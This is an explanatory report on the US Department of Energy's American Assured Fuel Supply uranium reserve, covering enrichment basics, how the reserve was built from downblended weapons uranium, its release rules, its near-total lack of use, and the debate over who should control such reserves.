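# The American Assured Fuel Supply and reserves held by supplier states

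## Reactor fuel and the fear of losing supply

The American Assured Fuel Supply (AFS) is a fuel bank, a stock of reactor-grade uranium that the US Department of Energy made from surplus weapons material and keeps for buyers at home and abroad whose normal supply fails. Many countries with nuclear power depend on foreign companies for their fuel, and a country that doubts its suppliers may decide to build its own fuel plant, which can also make material for bombs. If a backup stock removes the doubt, it may also remove a reason for building the plant. Whether it removes the doubt depends largely on who owns the stock and who decides when to open it. A similar question arises over AI computing capacity, which also comes from a few countries and which a government might hold in reserve for its allies.

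### From mine to reactor

Natural uranium is a mixture of isotopes, forms of the same element that differ in weight. It is about 99.3% U-238 and 0.7% U-235. U-235 atoms split readily enough to keep a chain reaction going, and most power reactors need fuel that is 3% to 5% U-235. The percentage of U-235 in uranium is called its assay.

Miners dig out uranium ore or, as is now usual in the United States, pump an acid or alkaline solution through it underground and recover the uranium that dissolves. A mill then produces a dry oxide concentrate that is more than 80% uranium. A large reactor (1,000 megawatts) needs about 200 tonnes of concentrate a year, according to *Nuclear Fuel Cycle Overview*, a guide from the World Nuclear Association, the industry's trade body. The International Energy Agency (IEA) reports in *Multiple signs point towards a new era for nuclear power* that four countries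 mine more than three-quarters of the world's uranium.

A conversion plant next combines the uranium with fluorine to make uranium hexafluoride (UF6), which is solid in storage and turns to gas when heated. Few such plants exist. The European Union has one, in France, and the United States has one, at Metropolis, Illinois. The World Nuclear Association's *US Nuclear Fuel Cycle* reports that the Metropolis plant's owner idled it in 2017, when the market was poor, and did not restart it until July 2023.

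Enrichment raises the assay. Molecules of UF6 that contain U-235 are about one percent lighter than the rest. A centrifuge spins the gas at 50,000 revolutions a minute or more and drives the heavier molecules towards its wall, so the gas near the axis holds slightly more U-235. One machine enriches the gas very little, so operators link hundreds or thousands of them, each passing its slightly enriched gas forward and its slightly depleted gas back. The process produces a small amount of enriched UF6 and a much larger amount of depleted uranium, called tails, which usually still contains 0.2% to 0.4% U-235.

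Power companies generally bring their own natural uranium to the enricher and pay for the effort of separation, which the industry measures in separative work units (SWU). The definition, as the US Energy Information Administration (EIA) gives it in its *Uranium Marketing Annual Report* (2026), is:

SWU = W·V(xw) + P·V(xp) − F·V(xf), with V(x) = (1 − 2x) ln((1 − x)/x)

Here F, P and W are the kilograms of feed, product and tails, and xf, xp and xw are the shares of U-235 in each. The function V is zero for an even mixture of the two isotopes and grows as the mixture becomes purer in either one. Making one kilogram of product at 5% from natural uranium at 0.7%, with tails at 0.3%, takes (5 − 0.3)/(0.7 − 0.3) = 11.75 kilograms of feed, because the U-235 that goes in must equal the U-235 that comes out. The other 10.75 kilograms become tails. The work is then 10.75 × 5.771 + 2.650 − 11.75 ×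 4.885, or 7.29 SWU. An enricher can also do more work to use less ore, or the reverse. In the World Nuclear Association's *Uranium Enrichment*, the same kilogram takes 7.9 SWU and 10.4 kilograms of feed with tails at 0.25%, and 8.9 SWU and 9.4 kilograms of feed at 0.20%. A large reactor needs roughly 140,000 SWU a year.

Uranium with less than 20% U-235 is low-enriched uranium (LEU). LEU enriched to between 5% and 20% is called high-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU). Many new reactor designs need HALEU, but only Russia and China currently have the plants to make it at scale. Uranium enriched to 20% or more is highly enriched uranium (HEU), and weapons designers prefer enrichment above 90%. Mixing HEU with uranium that contains little U-235, which the industry calls downblending, produces LEU, including HALEU, without further enrichment.

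In the last step, fabrication, a plant turns the enriched UF6 back into an oxide, presses it into ceramic pellets, loads the pellets into zirconium-alloy tubes and bundles the tubes into fuel assemblies. An assembly has to match its reactor, and regulators must approve it for that reactor. UF6 is not tied to one reactor in this way, so it is the convenient form for a reserve, but whoever draws on the reserve must still find a fabricator.

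### How long a reactor runs without deliveries

A gas-fired power station stops soon after its pipeline closes, but a reactor already has its fuel in its core. Operators typically refuel every 18 to 24 months (EIA, 2023), and each time they replace about a third of the assemblies, according to Industrial Info Resources' *Fall Nuclear Plant Refueling and Maintenance Outage Time is Here*. A large reactor that uses about 20 tonnes of LEU a year therefore takes on some 30 to 40 tonnes in each fresh batch, called a reload. If a supplier stops deliveries the week after a refuelling, the plant's output is unaffected for well over a year.

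Stocks add more time. EU power companies hold enough to run their reactors for about two years, mostly as UF6 (natural or enriched) and finished fuel, according to the *ESA Annual Report 2024* (2025) from the Euratom Supply Agency, the EU body that monitors nuclear fuel supply. American reactor owners held uranium equivalent to 118 million pounds of concentrate at the end of 2025. They loaded 40.9 million pounds that year and 48.1 million the year before, so the stock equals two and a half to three years of use. That somewhat overstates their safety, because EIA counts uranium that still awaits conversion, enrichment or fabrication, and some of it is at plants abroad, where a foreign government could hold it up.

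A delay of a year or two gives a buyer time to sign with another seller, if one has spare capacity, but is too short for anyone to build a plant. Urenco, the British-Dutch-German enrichment company, announced a large expansion in New Mexico in June 2026 and expects the first new machines to start producing in 2032. Orano, its French competitor, plans to open a plant in Tennessee in January 2032.

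### Why enrichment is the sensitive step

Reactor fuel enriched to 5% cannot explode like a bomb. But most of the work of making bomb material from natural uranium goes into raising it from 0.7% to 5%, because the enricher has to handle much more U-238 at the start than later. In May 2026, the physicist John Holdren calculated in *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs* that making a kilogram of 93% uranium from natural uranium takes about 202 separative work units (SWU). Making it from reactor fuel takes 19.7 kilograms of 5% fuel and another 58 SWU. Producing that fuel already took 143.6 SWU, so 71% of the work is done before a government makes any decision about weapons.

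About 2,900 modern centrifuges can serve one large reactor. By Holdren's figures, the same machines could instead enrich enough uranium each year for about 15 simple gun-type bombs, at 10,000 separative work units each, or about 30 implosion bombs, which need half as much uranium. A country with one enrichment plant for a modest power programme could therefore, in principle, use it to enrich uranium for weapons, which is why international inspectors watch such plants closely.

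The non-proliferation case for fuel assurances is that a government that trusts its suppliers has one less reason to build an enrichment plant. It is hard to tell how much this reason matters in practice, as Iran shows. Russia supplies the fuel for Iran's only power reactor, at Bushehr. Before the American strikes of June 2025, Iran's own centrifuges could deliver an estimated 60,000 to 100,000 SWU a year. Bushehr needs about 150,000, but 60,000 would have been enough for about six gun-type bombs. Holdren lists three possible motives for Iran's enrichment: a weapons option, a hedge against a Russian cut-off, and a start towards fuelling future reactors. He thinks a combination is most likely. An assurance of supply addresses the fear of a cut-off and, to some extent, the need to fuel future reactors, but not the wish for a weapons option.

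Governments guard the technology because of this sensitivity, and the plants cost billions, which helps keep the number of sellers small. Four companies hold more than 99% of the world's enrichment capacity, and one of them, a Russian company, holds about 40%, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the auditor of the US Congress, in *Nuclear Fuel* (2026). The table gives the World Nuclear Association's projections for 2025 and the shares calculated from them.

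| Company | Plants in | Capacity, million SWU a year | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosatom | Russia | 27.1 | 43% |
| Urenco | UK, Germany, Netherlands, US | 17.9 | 28% |
| CNNC | China | 10.0 | 16% |
| Orano | France | 7.5 | 12% |
| All others | Japan, Brazil | 0.4 | under 1% |

A foreign buyer has fewer than four suppliers to choose from, because CNNC mostly serves Chinese reactors. A buyer that also avoids Russia is left with Urenco and Orano.

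The United States keeps a fuel reserve for other countries but is a large importer of enriched uranium. Its reactors need at least 13 million SWU a year, and its one commercial enrichment plant, which belongs to Urenco, can supply 4.3 million. Congress banned imports of Russian LEU from August 2024 but allowed waivers until the end of 2027. Russia's share of American enrichment purchases still rose from about 20% in 2024 to 26% in 2025.

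### Four ways supply can fail

The simplest cause of a supply interruption is a technical failure, such as a breakdown or a missing part. Centrus, an American enrichment company, expected to produce 900 kilograms of HALEU in 2024 but could not deliver that amount because the Department of Energy was late in supplying the special cylinders that hold the material.

In a market shortage, the world or a region has too little capacity for everyone who wants to buy, even though nobody has broken a contract. Shortages in this industry tend to follow gluts. The spot price of enrichment fell from $160 per SWU in 2010 to $60 in March 2016, and companies postponed or cancelled new capacity. By 2024 the average spot price had climbed to about $173.

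Buyers and sellers have commercial disputes over price, quality or contract terms. For example, an enricher that runs its machines at a lower tails assay than the contract specifies needs less natural uranium than the customer supplied, and can sell the surplus for its own profit. Power companies increasingly press for a share of that gain. Such disputes can go to arbitration, and the customer can usually buy elsewhere in the meantime.

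A political refusal happens when the supplier's government stops a delivery that the company would otherwise make. Iranian officials can cite their country's experience with Eurodif, a French enrichment plant that opened in 1978. Iran was one of five national owners. The arrangement gave it a claim on part of the output but no access to the technology, and Iran did not get the full benefit of that claim.

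Real disruptions do not always fit one of these descriptions. The Euratom Supply Agency estimates that enrichment plants in the EU, the United States and allied countries fall short of those countries' needs by more than 9 million SWU a year. The World Nuclear Association, however, describes a significant surplus of capacity worldwide. Much of that capacity is in Russia, so what looks like a market shortage in the West is due in good part to the buyers' own politics.

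Political disputes can also cut off the supply of fuel assemblies, which a stock of UF6 cannot replace. Several EU countries run Russian-designed reactors and long depended on one Russian supplier for their assemblies. Enriched uranium from elsewhere would have been of little use to them without approved assemblies. Bulgaria and Finland first loaded American-made replacements of the newer designs in 2024, and by the end of 2025 every EU operator of such reactors had a contract with a non-Russian supplier, as World Nuclear News reported in *US, EU bodies report on nuclear fuel market situation*.

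The dispute about reserves is mostly about the risk that a government will refuse supply for political reasons. A power company can protect itself against breakdowns, shortages and contract disputes by holding larger stocks and using a second supplier, and competing suppliers have good reason to take the business. But when a government bans exports to a buyer, all the companies under its jurisdiction must comply, and friendly governments may tell theirs to do the same. Arbitrators can do little about such a ban. If the government that imposes it also owns the reserve, the buyer may lose access to its regular supply and the reserve at the same time.

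Some governments and analysts think the supplier state should hold the reserve, since it already has the uranium and the facilities and can act without waiting for an international agreement. The American Assured Fuel Supply (AFS) is based on this reasoning. Others want an international body to decide when to release the fuel, so that a dispute between one government and a buyer cannot block access to it. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civil nuclear sites around the world, has this role for reserves in Kazakhstan and Russia. Sceptics argue that reserves add little whoever controls them, because the market and power companies' own stocks are already enough to cover ordinary disruptions, and a government that wants enrichment for prestige or weapons will not give it up in exchange for a few reactor reloads stored abroad.

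## Why the United States built a fuel reserve and what it holds

The view that a supplier state should hold the reserve itself became American policy on 26 September 2005. That day, Energy Secretary Samuel Bodman told the General Conference of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that his department would set aside up to 17 tonnes of highly enriched uranium (HEU) for "an IAEA verifiable assured supply arrangement", according to the IAEA's *Record of the First Meeting* (2005). Gregory Schulte, the American ambassador to the agency, then explained that the United States wanted tighter controls on enrichment and on reprocessing, which extracts plutonium from used fuel. Countries that gave up both would get a backup supply for their reactors.

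President George W. Bush had argued in a February 2004 speech that no country needs enrichment or reprocessing for peaceful nuclear power and that suppliers should guarantee access to fuel at a reasonable cost. The timing of Bodman's 2005 speech was pointed, since the IAEA's board had found Iran in non-compliance with its obligations two days earlier. Iran was among the countries that objected to the whole approach. They argued that it would deny them technology they had a right to and leave them at the mercy of outside suppliers, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Proposes Nuclear Fuel Safety Net*.

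### The case for keeping the stock at home

The plan was attractive mainly because the uranium already existed. The United States had declared 174 tonnes of highly enriched uranium (HEU) surplus to its military needs in 1994, and it added up to 200 tonnes in the autumn of 2005. In 1996 the Department of Energy had decided to mix most of the first batch down to low-enriched uranium (LEU) and sell it as reactor fuel. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the branch of the department that manages weapons material, had treated about 120 tonnes by 2011, according to its *National Nuclear Security Administration Amended Record of Decision* (2011). To create a reserve, the department only had to keep some of the fuel it was already making. It needed no centrifuges because the government's old plants had enriched the uranium decades before.

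Downblending also eliminated weapons material, which the department saw as both a benefit in itself and an example to other nuclear powers. NNSA opened the work to IAEA inspection, so other governments did not have to rely on the American account alone.

Acting alone was likely to be quicker than negotiating with other governments. In February 2005, a group of experts convened by Mohamed ElBaradei, the IAEA's director general, set out five multilateral ways of producing and supplying fuel, but by the autumn governments had agreed on none of them. Bodman did not need their agreement. According to the Department of Energy's *Notice of Availability* (2011), which opened the reserve to buyers, laws of 1954 and 1978 already allowed his department to supply nuclear material to other countries under safeguards. American companies already had the licences to blend, store and ship the uranium, and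 NNSA expected to fit the stock into existing buildings.

The planners also wanted to avoid disrupting the ordinary market. In the notice, the department described the reserve as "modest in size" and said it intended to draw on it only after a buyer had exhausted every other option. It would charge market prices, so buyers would have no reason to prefer the reserve to a normal supplier. The effect on the domestic market mattered too, because American uranium producers compete with government sales. A 1996 law bars the department from making many of these sales if they would materially harm domestic mining, conversion or enrichment.

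The Department of Energy's *Excess Uranium Inventory Management Plan* (2008) proposed keeping the government's total sales in most years below 10% of what American reactors need, or about 5 million pounds of uranium concentrate. The reserve eventually held about 230 tonnes of low-enriched uranium. By the plan's conversion method, that equals about 2,140 tonnes of natural uranium, or 11% of a year's need. The reserve was therefore about as large as it could be without its release harming the domestic industry. Releasing all of it in one year would have slightly exceeded the guideline, though the department allowed exceptions and dropped the 10% figure in 2013.

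William Tobey, who ran NNSA's non-proliferation programmes, said in 2007 that the stock was for countries to use in a disruption "so that they don't have to pursue sensitive fuel cycle programs on their own". Even a small, cheap reserve could achieve this without ever being used, if it made governments less worried about their supply. Buyers would only need to believe that the United States would open it.

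Some of these advantages were smaller than they looked. By using surplus uranium, the department gave up the money it could have made by selling it. At April 2008 prices of $215 a kilogram for natural uranium in the form of uranium hexafluoride (UF6) and $143 per separative work unit (SWU), the 230 tonnes would have been worth about $760 million. The plan was not especially quick either. Schulte wrote to ElBaradei in September 2005 that he expected the fuel to be available in 2009, but the department did not accept requests until August 2011.

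The United States would also keep ownership of the reserve, and the Arms Control Association pointed out within weeks of the announcement that Congress could pass laws restricting how it worked. When Congress voted $49.5 million towards an IAEA fuel bank in its budget for 2008, it reasoned that the new bank freed up the American reserve, and recommended that the department let American buyers use that reserve as well. The foreign countries to which Bodman had offered the reserve would thus share it with American reactors, the largest fleet in the world.

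### From weapons uranium to reactor fuel

On 29 June 2007, NNSA (2007) announced a contract to downblend 17.4 tonnes of HEU and store the product for what it then called the Reliable Fuel Supply. The prime contractor was Wesdyne International, a subsidiary of the reactor and fuel company Westinghouse. Its subcontractor, Nuclear Fuel Services, did the blending at its plant in Erwin, Tennessee. HigherGov's *DEAC5207NA25729*, a copy of federal contract data, lists the contract at up to $105.3 million. By the end of September 2007, the department had blended or shipped 3.2 tonnes of the HEU.

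In 2007 NNSA planned to finish the work in 2010, but by 2011 it had moved the date to 2012. The department had completed most of the blending when it published its notice on 18 August 2011 and began to take requests. Steven Chu, who had succeeded Bodman as energy secretary, then presented the stock to the IAEA's members. *Remarks by Secretary of Energy Steven Chu to IAEA General Conference* listed the IAEA's own bank, a British supply mechanism and a Russian reserve as further assurances.

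By then the programme had a new name, the American Assured Fuel Supply (AFS). In 2005, ElBaradei had wanted to offer an "assurance" of supply to every country that met a fixed, apolitical set of criteria, while the Bush administration would promise only "reliable access", which left more to its own judgement. The new name used ElBaradei's stronger word, but the American government still decided who qualified.

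Schulte had limited the reserve to countries that gave up enrichment and reprocessing, and the department still described it that way in 2008. In its 2011 notice, the department dropped this as an explicit condition of sale and required only that a foreign user have "good nonproliferation credentials".

The arithmetic of the blending is simple, because mixing neither creates nor destroys U-235. The department expected about 290 tonnes of LEU, generally at an assay of 4.95%. The diluent, the low-assay uranium that goes into the mixture, makes up the difference in weight. The department's contractors normally bought natural uranium on the market for this purpose, because most of the government's own stocks were in the wrong chemical form or not pure enough. If they did so here, the balance is:

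- U-235 in the LEU: 290 × 4.95% = 14.4 tonnes
- Diluent: 290 − 17.4 = 272.6 tonnes
- U-235 in the diluent: 272.6 × 0.711% = 1.9 tonnes
- U-235 in the HEU: 14.4 − 1.9 = 12.4 tonnes, after rounding
- Average assay of the HEU: 12.4 ÷ 17.4 = 71%

The batch therefore cannot all have been the 90%-plus material that weapons designers prefer. If the diluent was instead depleted uranium at 0.25%, the HEU would have had to average about 79%. Either way, each tonne of HEU became nearly 17 tonnes of reactor-grade material. John Holdren's figures imply that a simple gun-type bomb needs about 50 kilograms of 93% uranium, so the 12.4 tonnes of U-235 would have been enough for some 270 such bombs.

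About 60 of the 290 tonnes never entered the reserve because the contractor took them as payment for blending and processing, and sold them. This was a fifth of the output, though NNSA had called it a "small fraction" in 2007. The sales hardly affected the market. The Department of Energy's *Excess Uranium Inventory Management Plan* (2013) puts the largest annual amount of AFS material available for sale between 2009 and 2012 at the equivalent of 86 tonnes of natural uranium, less than half a percent of what American reactors need in a year. The contractors also bought natural uranium for blending, which offset part of that amount.

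### Who keeps the uranium

The AFS is at Westinghouse's fuel fabrication plant in Columbia, South Carolina. NNSA arranged for the plant to store 40 tonnes separately and use the rest, about 190 tonnes, as part of its working inventory. Westinghouse can use the 190 tonnes in its ordinary business as long as it meets the contract's conditions for supplying LEU when the department asks for it, so for most of the reserve the government owns a claim on a quantity of LEU rather than particular cylinders.

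The arrangement makes good use of a stock that might otherwise sit idle for decades, and it requires no new building. In 2008 the Department of Energy considered keeping LEU at its own former enrichment sites in Kentucky and Ohio, physically separate from other uranium, which would have been easier for an outsider to check. Under the Columbia arrangement, the department depends on Westinghouse to keep enough uranium on hand. That would be hardest in a severe shortage, when the company's other customers would also be pressing for deliveries.

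Storing the reserve at a fuel plant helps some buyers more than others. If a reactor already runs on assemblies that Westinghouse makes in Columbia, the UF6 can be made into fuel on the same site. Other buyers must ship it to their own fabricator, perhaps in another country. The uranium's assay of 4.95% suits the reactors that most countries operate now, but not new designs that need high-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU).

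### How far 230 tonnes goes

One measure of the reserve is the enrichment work that a buyer would have to pay for to make the same product. The answer depends on the assay of the tails, the depleted uranium left over from enrichment. At 0.25%, a common level, a kilogram of LEU at 4.95% requires 10.2 kilograms of natural uranium and leaves 9.2 kilograms of tails. With the separative work formula from the previous section, and natural uranium at 0.711%, the work per kilogram is:

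9.195 × 5.959 + 2.662 − 10.195 × 4.869 = 7.82 SWU

Producing the 230 tonnes therefore takes about 1.8 million SWU and 2,350 tonnes of natural uranium. With tails at 0.3%, the enricher would use more natural uranium and only 1.6 million SWU. Urenco's plant in New Mexico would need about five months at full output to replace the stock.

The reserve would supply all 96 American commercial reactors for only six weeks. They need about 2,000 tonnes of LEU a year, or roughly 15 million SWU, according to GAO. If American buyers lost just their Russian supply, the reserve could fill the gap for nearly seven months at Russia's 2024 share of about 20%, or a little over five months at its 2025 share of 26%.

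The department describes the reserve as "approximately 6 reloads for an average 1000 MW reactor", which is the same amount of fuel as the six-week supply. Six reloads from 230 tonnes are 38 tonnes each. The average American reactor is about 1000 MW and uses nearly 21 tonnes a year, so one reload lasts about 22 months. Six reloads would therefore run one reactor for 11 years, or 96 reactors for six weeks.

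Officials have used other reload counts, which makes the figures hard to compare. In October 2005 a government spokesperson told the Arms Control Association's magazine that the HEU would yield about ten reloads. The table is based on the assumption that the spokesperson was counting all the LEU, before the contractor's share was deducted. The last column shows how long each reload would last in the average American reactor.

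| Source | LEU, tonnes | Reloads | Tonnes per reload | Months per reload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spokesperson, in Arms Control Association | 290 | 10 | 29 | 17 |
| Department of Energy, 2008 plan | 670 | 20 | 33.5 | 19 |
| Department of Energy, 2011 notice | 230 | 6 | 38 | 22 |

The number of reloads fell from ten to six partly because the assumed size of a reload grew. The rest of the fall came from using some of the uranium to pay for the work. At the 33.5 tonnes per reload assumed in the 2008 plan, today's stock would make almost seven reloads.

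The 670 tonnes in the second row were a target. In 2008 the department thought it prudent to hold that much LEU against a disruption of enrichment worldwide. It expected to get about 500 tonnes by having natural uranium enriched, if it could find the capacity, and the rest from HEU, including the batch that became the AFS. The AFS holds about a third of the target. The full 670 tonnes would have covered only four months of American demand.

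The reserve looks more useful to the countries for which Bodman first announced it. A country with two large reactors could run them on the 230 tonnes for more than five years, ample time to find another supplier and perhaps enough for new enrichment capacity to be built elsewhere. Whether the reserve is adequate therefore depends on how many buyers need it at once. It is large if one government cuts off one small customer, but if a major enricher drops out of the market, American and foreign power companies would both have a claim on it, and it could not supply either group for long.

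The 230-tonne figure is a projection that the department published in 2011, before the blending was complete. The department's 2013 plan confirmed that NNSA had downblended all the HEU for the AFS, and described the product as a backup or emergency supply with no firm date for entering the market. The plan gave no separate tonnage for the AFS and grouped it with another LEU stock, which the department held as a backup for a programme to turn surplus plutonium into reactor fuel. The 230 tonnes is therefore the planned size, which later sales, additions or losses could have changed.

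Building a reserve from weapons HEU would be harder now. GAO reports that the government has assigned 160 of the 200 tonnes of HEU it released from weapons use in 2005 to naval reactors, 20 to research reactors and medical isotopes, and only 20 to downblending. NNSA expects to finish its current downblending programme, whose LEU goes to two power reactors that also make tritium for nuclear weapons, by 2027. Developers of new reactors want HALEU, some of which also comes from HEU, and the Department of Energy expects them to ask for more than it can supply before commercial production begins. Congress ordered support for new American enrichment plants in a 2023 law, but until the new plants run, a larger reserve would have to compete with ordinary customers for the same limited output.

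## How the American reserve is released and how often it has been used

Suppose a utility runs two 1,000-megawatt reactors in a country without an enrichment plant. A dispute between governments stops deliveries from its usual enricher, and its own stocks will last another 18 months. It wants one reload of 38 tonnes from the American Assured Fuel Supply (AFS). The utility could not submit the request itself. Five American government bodies would handle it: the Departments of Energy, State, Commerce and Defense, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civil nuclear material.

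### Applying through an American company

Under rules it published in 2011, the Department of Energy sells uranium from the reserve only to American citizens and companies, who then resell it to the reactor's operator. A foreign utility therefore has to buy through an American supplier, which is simple for a regular customer of Westinghouse. A utility that has bought everything from Russia would first need to find an American company willing to buy the uranium, accept liability for it and export it. Most applicants would probably be large American fuel suppliers and fabricators, according to the department's *Supporting Statement for the Extension of Collection of Information* (2024), which it filed to renew its permission to collect applications.

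The company answers eight questions, which the department published in the Federal Register (2013). It names the operator and the country, states how much uranium the operator wants and when the fuel will go into the reactor, and explains how it will obtain an export licence. It must also show that it can collect the material from Westinghouse's site in South Carolina. The department estimates that answering the questions takes eight hours. Applicants could email their answers in 2021, according to the Department of Energy's *Supporting Statement for the Extension of Collection of Information* (2021), but by 2024 the department accepted them only by post.

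### Proving that the market has failed

The hardest part of the application is probably providing facts to show that low-enriched uranium (LEU) is unavailable in the time the operator needs it. Since the reserve is a last resort, the utility in the example would presumably approach Urenco and Orano first and document that they refused or could not deliver in time.

It is unclear how far a utility would have to search for another supplier before it could draw on the reserve. In 2011 the Department of Energy wrote of a disruption "that cannot be addressed by normal market mechanisms", which could cover a single customer whom nobody will serve. In 2024 it described what sounds like a much larger disruption, an unprecedented one in global supply in which no supplier anywhere in the world is able to deliver to an end user. On a strict reading of the 2024 wording, a utility might not qualify as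 long as Russia's Rosatom was willing to sell. It is also unclear whether an enricher counts as "able" to deliver if it has the uranium but its government forbids the sale. No case has yet required the department to settle either question.

A utility has to secure its uranium many months before a refuelling, as the Department of Energy acknowledges in its *Instructions for Requesting a Waiver from the Secretary of Energy* (2024), which cover exceptions to the ban on Russian imports. Fabrication takes time too, so the utility needs an answer well before its 18 months are up. But the more time it has left, the harder it is to prove that it won't find a seller. The department applies the same reasoning to Russian imports, asking for more evidence if the refuelling is further off.

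### Approval in Washington

The department requires the operator's country to have "good nonproliferation credentials", but in 2011 it did not define the term. In the application it asks only whether the country has outstanding issues with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) over its comprehensive safeguards agreement, the treaty that lets the agency check that the country's nuclear material stays in peaceful use. The applicant must describe any outstanding issue, but an issue does not automatically disqualify the country. The department does not ask about enrichment plants, so a country that has one could in principle qualify.

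A committee inside the department, chaired by the non-proliferation office of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), then reviews the request. The other members are staff from NNSA's materials management office and the department's offices for nuclear energy and environmental management, and lawyers from both organisations. Their aims may differ, because the non-proliferation staff have a reason to favour foreign buyers, while the nuclear energy office is responsible for helping American reactors keep running. The committee has no outside members and can only make a recommendation. The department expects an application to take 18 hours of staff time and cost it about $2,300, which seems low for a request that could involve a diplomatic dispute.

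Some sales must also pass the 1996 law's test of harm to the American uranium industry. The department assesses the effect on the market, and the Secretary of Energy decides whether the sale passes. In 2011 the department did not specify which sales from the reserve would need to be tested.

A request for one reload should easily pass the test for market harm. By the conversion method in the department's 2008 plan, the 38 tonnes of LEU in a reload equals about 354 tonnes of natural uranium, less than 2% of what American reactors need in a year. Even a request for the whole reserve might do little harm in a severe shortage, because domestic producers would already have sold all they could make. A request that large would be harder to justify if a few foreign buyers had lost their supply for political reasons while the American market was calm. The quality of the department's analysis could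 also be a problem. GAO found in 2014 that studies the department had commissioned on the market effects of its other uranium transfers lacked transparency and clear descriptions of their methods.

The State Department must approve any release of uranium for use abroad, but not releases to American reactors. The Department of Energy also has to consult the Departments of Commerce and Defense. If a foreign utility lost its supplier because of a dispute between governments, the State Department could block the release because the United States is a party to that dispute or sides with the other government. By contrast, the IAEA decides on releases from the reserves in Kazakhstan and Russia.

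The Secretary of Energy makes the final decision on the sale. The American company then needs an export licence from the NRC, unless it already has a suitable one. The NRC is a separate regulator, so the secretary's approval does not guarantee the licence.

The department has set no deadline for answering requests, but it promises an answer "within a reasonable time period", taking into account the requester's needs and "other relevant and necessary governmental interests". If several requests arrive together, it may rank them, but it has published no criteria for doing so. The reserve holds only about six reloads, and American utilities can also apply, so the ranking could decide who gets any fuel.

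### What the buyer pays for

The department sets the price when it delivers the uranium, using market indices where practical. Enrichment alone for a 38-tonne reload would cost about $51 million at the average spot price for 2024, and the buyer would also pay for the natural uranium and its conversion. In a shortage bad enough to open the reserve, prices would probably be much higher. The AFS therefore protects a utility against having no fuel but not against high prices. The money goes to the US Treasury, so the department could not simply spend it on refilling the stock.

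The buyer receives only uranium hexafluoride (UF6) and must pay separately for fabrication. The government warrants only that Westinghouse can certify that the material meets the industry's standard specification. Once ownership passes, the American company is responsible for transport, insurance, safety and liability.

### One application in nearly thirteen years

The department expected at most one applicant a year when it set up the application process, according to *The American Assured Fuel Supply Program*, OMB.report's copy of the government's record. By January 2021, more than nine years after it began taking requests, it had received no applications. By May 2024 it had received one, which the applicant withdrew before the department acted on it.

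The Department of Energy describes the application as "withdrawn as untimely" and says it raised unique issues that officials considered "unripe". These words suggest that the applicant applied before it had lost its supply. The application arrived between January 2021 and May 2024, and Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, so a company worried about its Russian deliveries might have tried to arrange a backup, but this is a guess. The department has not named the applicant, explained the unique issues or disclosed whether the fuel was for an American or a foreign reactor. It does not intend to publish what applicants send, although it will release information that is not commercially confidential on request.

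Despite the lack of applications, the department reported that the reserve was "of great interest" at two events it took part in, both organised by the Nuclear Energy Institute, the American industry's association. But the kind of disruption the department has in mind, a complete disruption of LEU supply, had never occurred, according to its 2024 filing.

Neither a sale from the reserve nor the applicant's name had become public by December 2026. The basic rules have stayed the same. The department asked for comments on continuing the application process in the Federal Register's *Agency Information Collection Extension* (2024), and the current approval runs until 31 August 2027, according to Class Weekly's *The American Assured Fuel Supply Program*.

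### The ban on Russian uranium

The reserve came closest to being tested when Congress banned imports of Russian LEU. A week after President Biden signed the law in May 2024, the Department of Energy explained that a company could get a waiver to continue importing if it had no "alternative viable source" of LEU or if the import was in the national interest. The department said that the AFS did not count as an alternative source and that companies did not have to apply to it before requesting a waiver.

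The department did not explain why it didn't tell companies to use the AFS first, but there is a good practical argument for that decision. The law allowed waivers for up to 470 tonnes of Russian LEU in 2025, about twice the size of the reserve. If companies had been told to use the AFS first, they could have emptied it within about six months, leaving nothing for a worse emergency. GAO reports that Centrus received waivers in 2024 and 2025 so that it could keep its delivery commitments to utilities through 2027.

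The department was also prepared to rely on Russian uranium for customers abroad. It presumed that an import was in the national interest if it supported an existing arrangement to fuel a foreign power plant, because the plant's country might otherwise turn to a non-American supplier. Bodman had announced the reserve to keep foreign reactors supplied, but when the department foresaw a risk to those customers, it preferred to let the Russian deliveries continue.

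### Two readings of an unused reserve

The reserve may reassure buyers even if it never sells any fuel, as William Tobey's 2007 argument implies. It may also restrain suppliers, because a government considering cutting off a customer knows that the customer may turn to the United States. Strict conditions help by keeping the stock intact and discouraging utilities from using it as an ordinary supplier. On this reading, the department has received almost no applications because the reserve and the market are both working.

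The department's claim that there has never been a complete disruption also covers the decades before 2011. If none happened before the reserve existed, their absence since then is no evidence that the reserve prevents them. The reserve could still have discouraged smaller, political refusals, but the department would have no record of a threat that a government never made.

On a sceptical reading, almost no buyer could meet the conditions, so the AFS might not reassure a government that examined them closely. If one government refuses the utility in the example, an enricher in another country can usually sell to it. If every enricher refuses, the American government probably objects to the buyer too, and the State Department is unlikely to approve a sale. If enrichment fails worldwide, the State Department might well agree, but American utilities would also be applying, and the stock would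 last them six weeks. The reserve would be most useful in a few cases in between, for example if Urenco and Orano had sold all their output and the buyer could not deal with Russia.

This reading, however, assumes that the department would apply its strictest wording literally. The requirement to exhaust the market is a policy the department adopted, and a secretary who wanted to help an ally could interpret it generously. Although the utility cannot plan its refuelling around that possibility, a government thinking of cutting off the utility's fuel cannot rule it out.

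The single application fits both accounts. The applicant may have found fuel elsewhere, in which case the market worked and the department was right to hold the reserve back. Or it may have learned that the department would promise nothing until a crisis had already begun. Knowing who the applicant was and where it later bought fuel would help settle which is true. One case still could not show whether the reserve has influenced governments. That would take evidence that a country gave up an enrichment plan partly because of the AFS, or that a supplier dropped a threat because of it, and the department's filings contain no evidence of either.

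A harder test could come when the last waivers for Russian uranium end, no later than 1 January 2028. GAO says it is unclear whether the industry will have enough supply after that. The department's permission to collect applications expires four months before that deadline, and the department could not accept any without a renewal. Its renewal request should show whether anyone has applied since May 2024.

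## The case for putting the release decision in international hands

The State Department must approve every foreign release from the American Assured Fuel Supply (AFS), so a country that lost its fuel in a dispute with the United States would have to ask the United States for help. Supporters of international control think this defeats the purpose of a reserve, because a government's promise to open a stockpile cannot reassure a buyer who fears that government.

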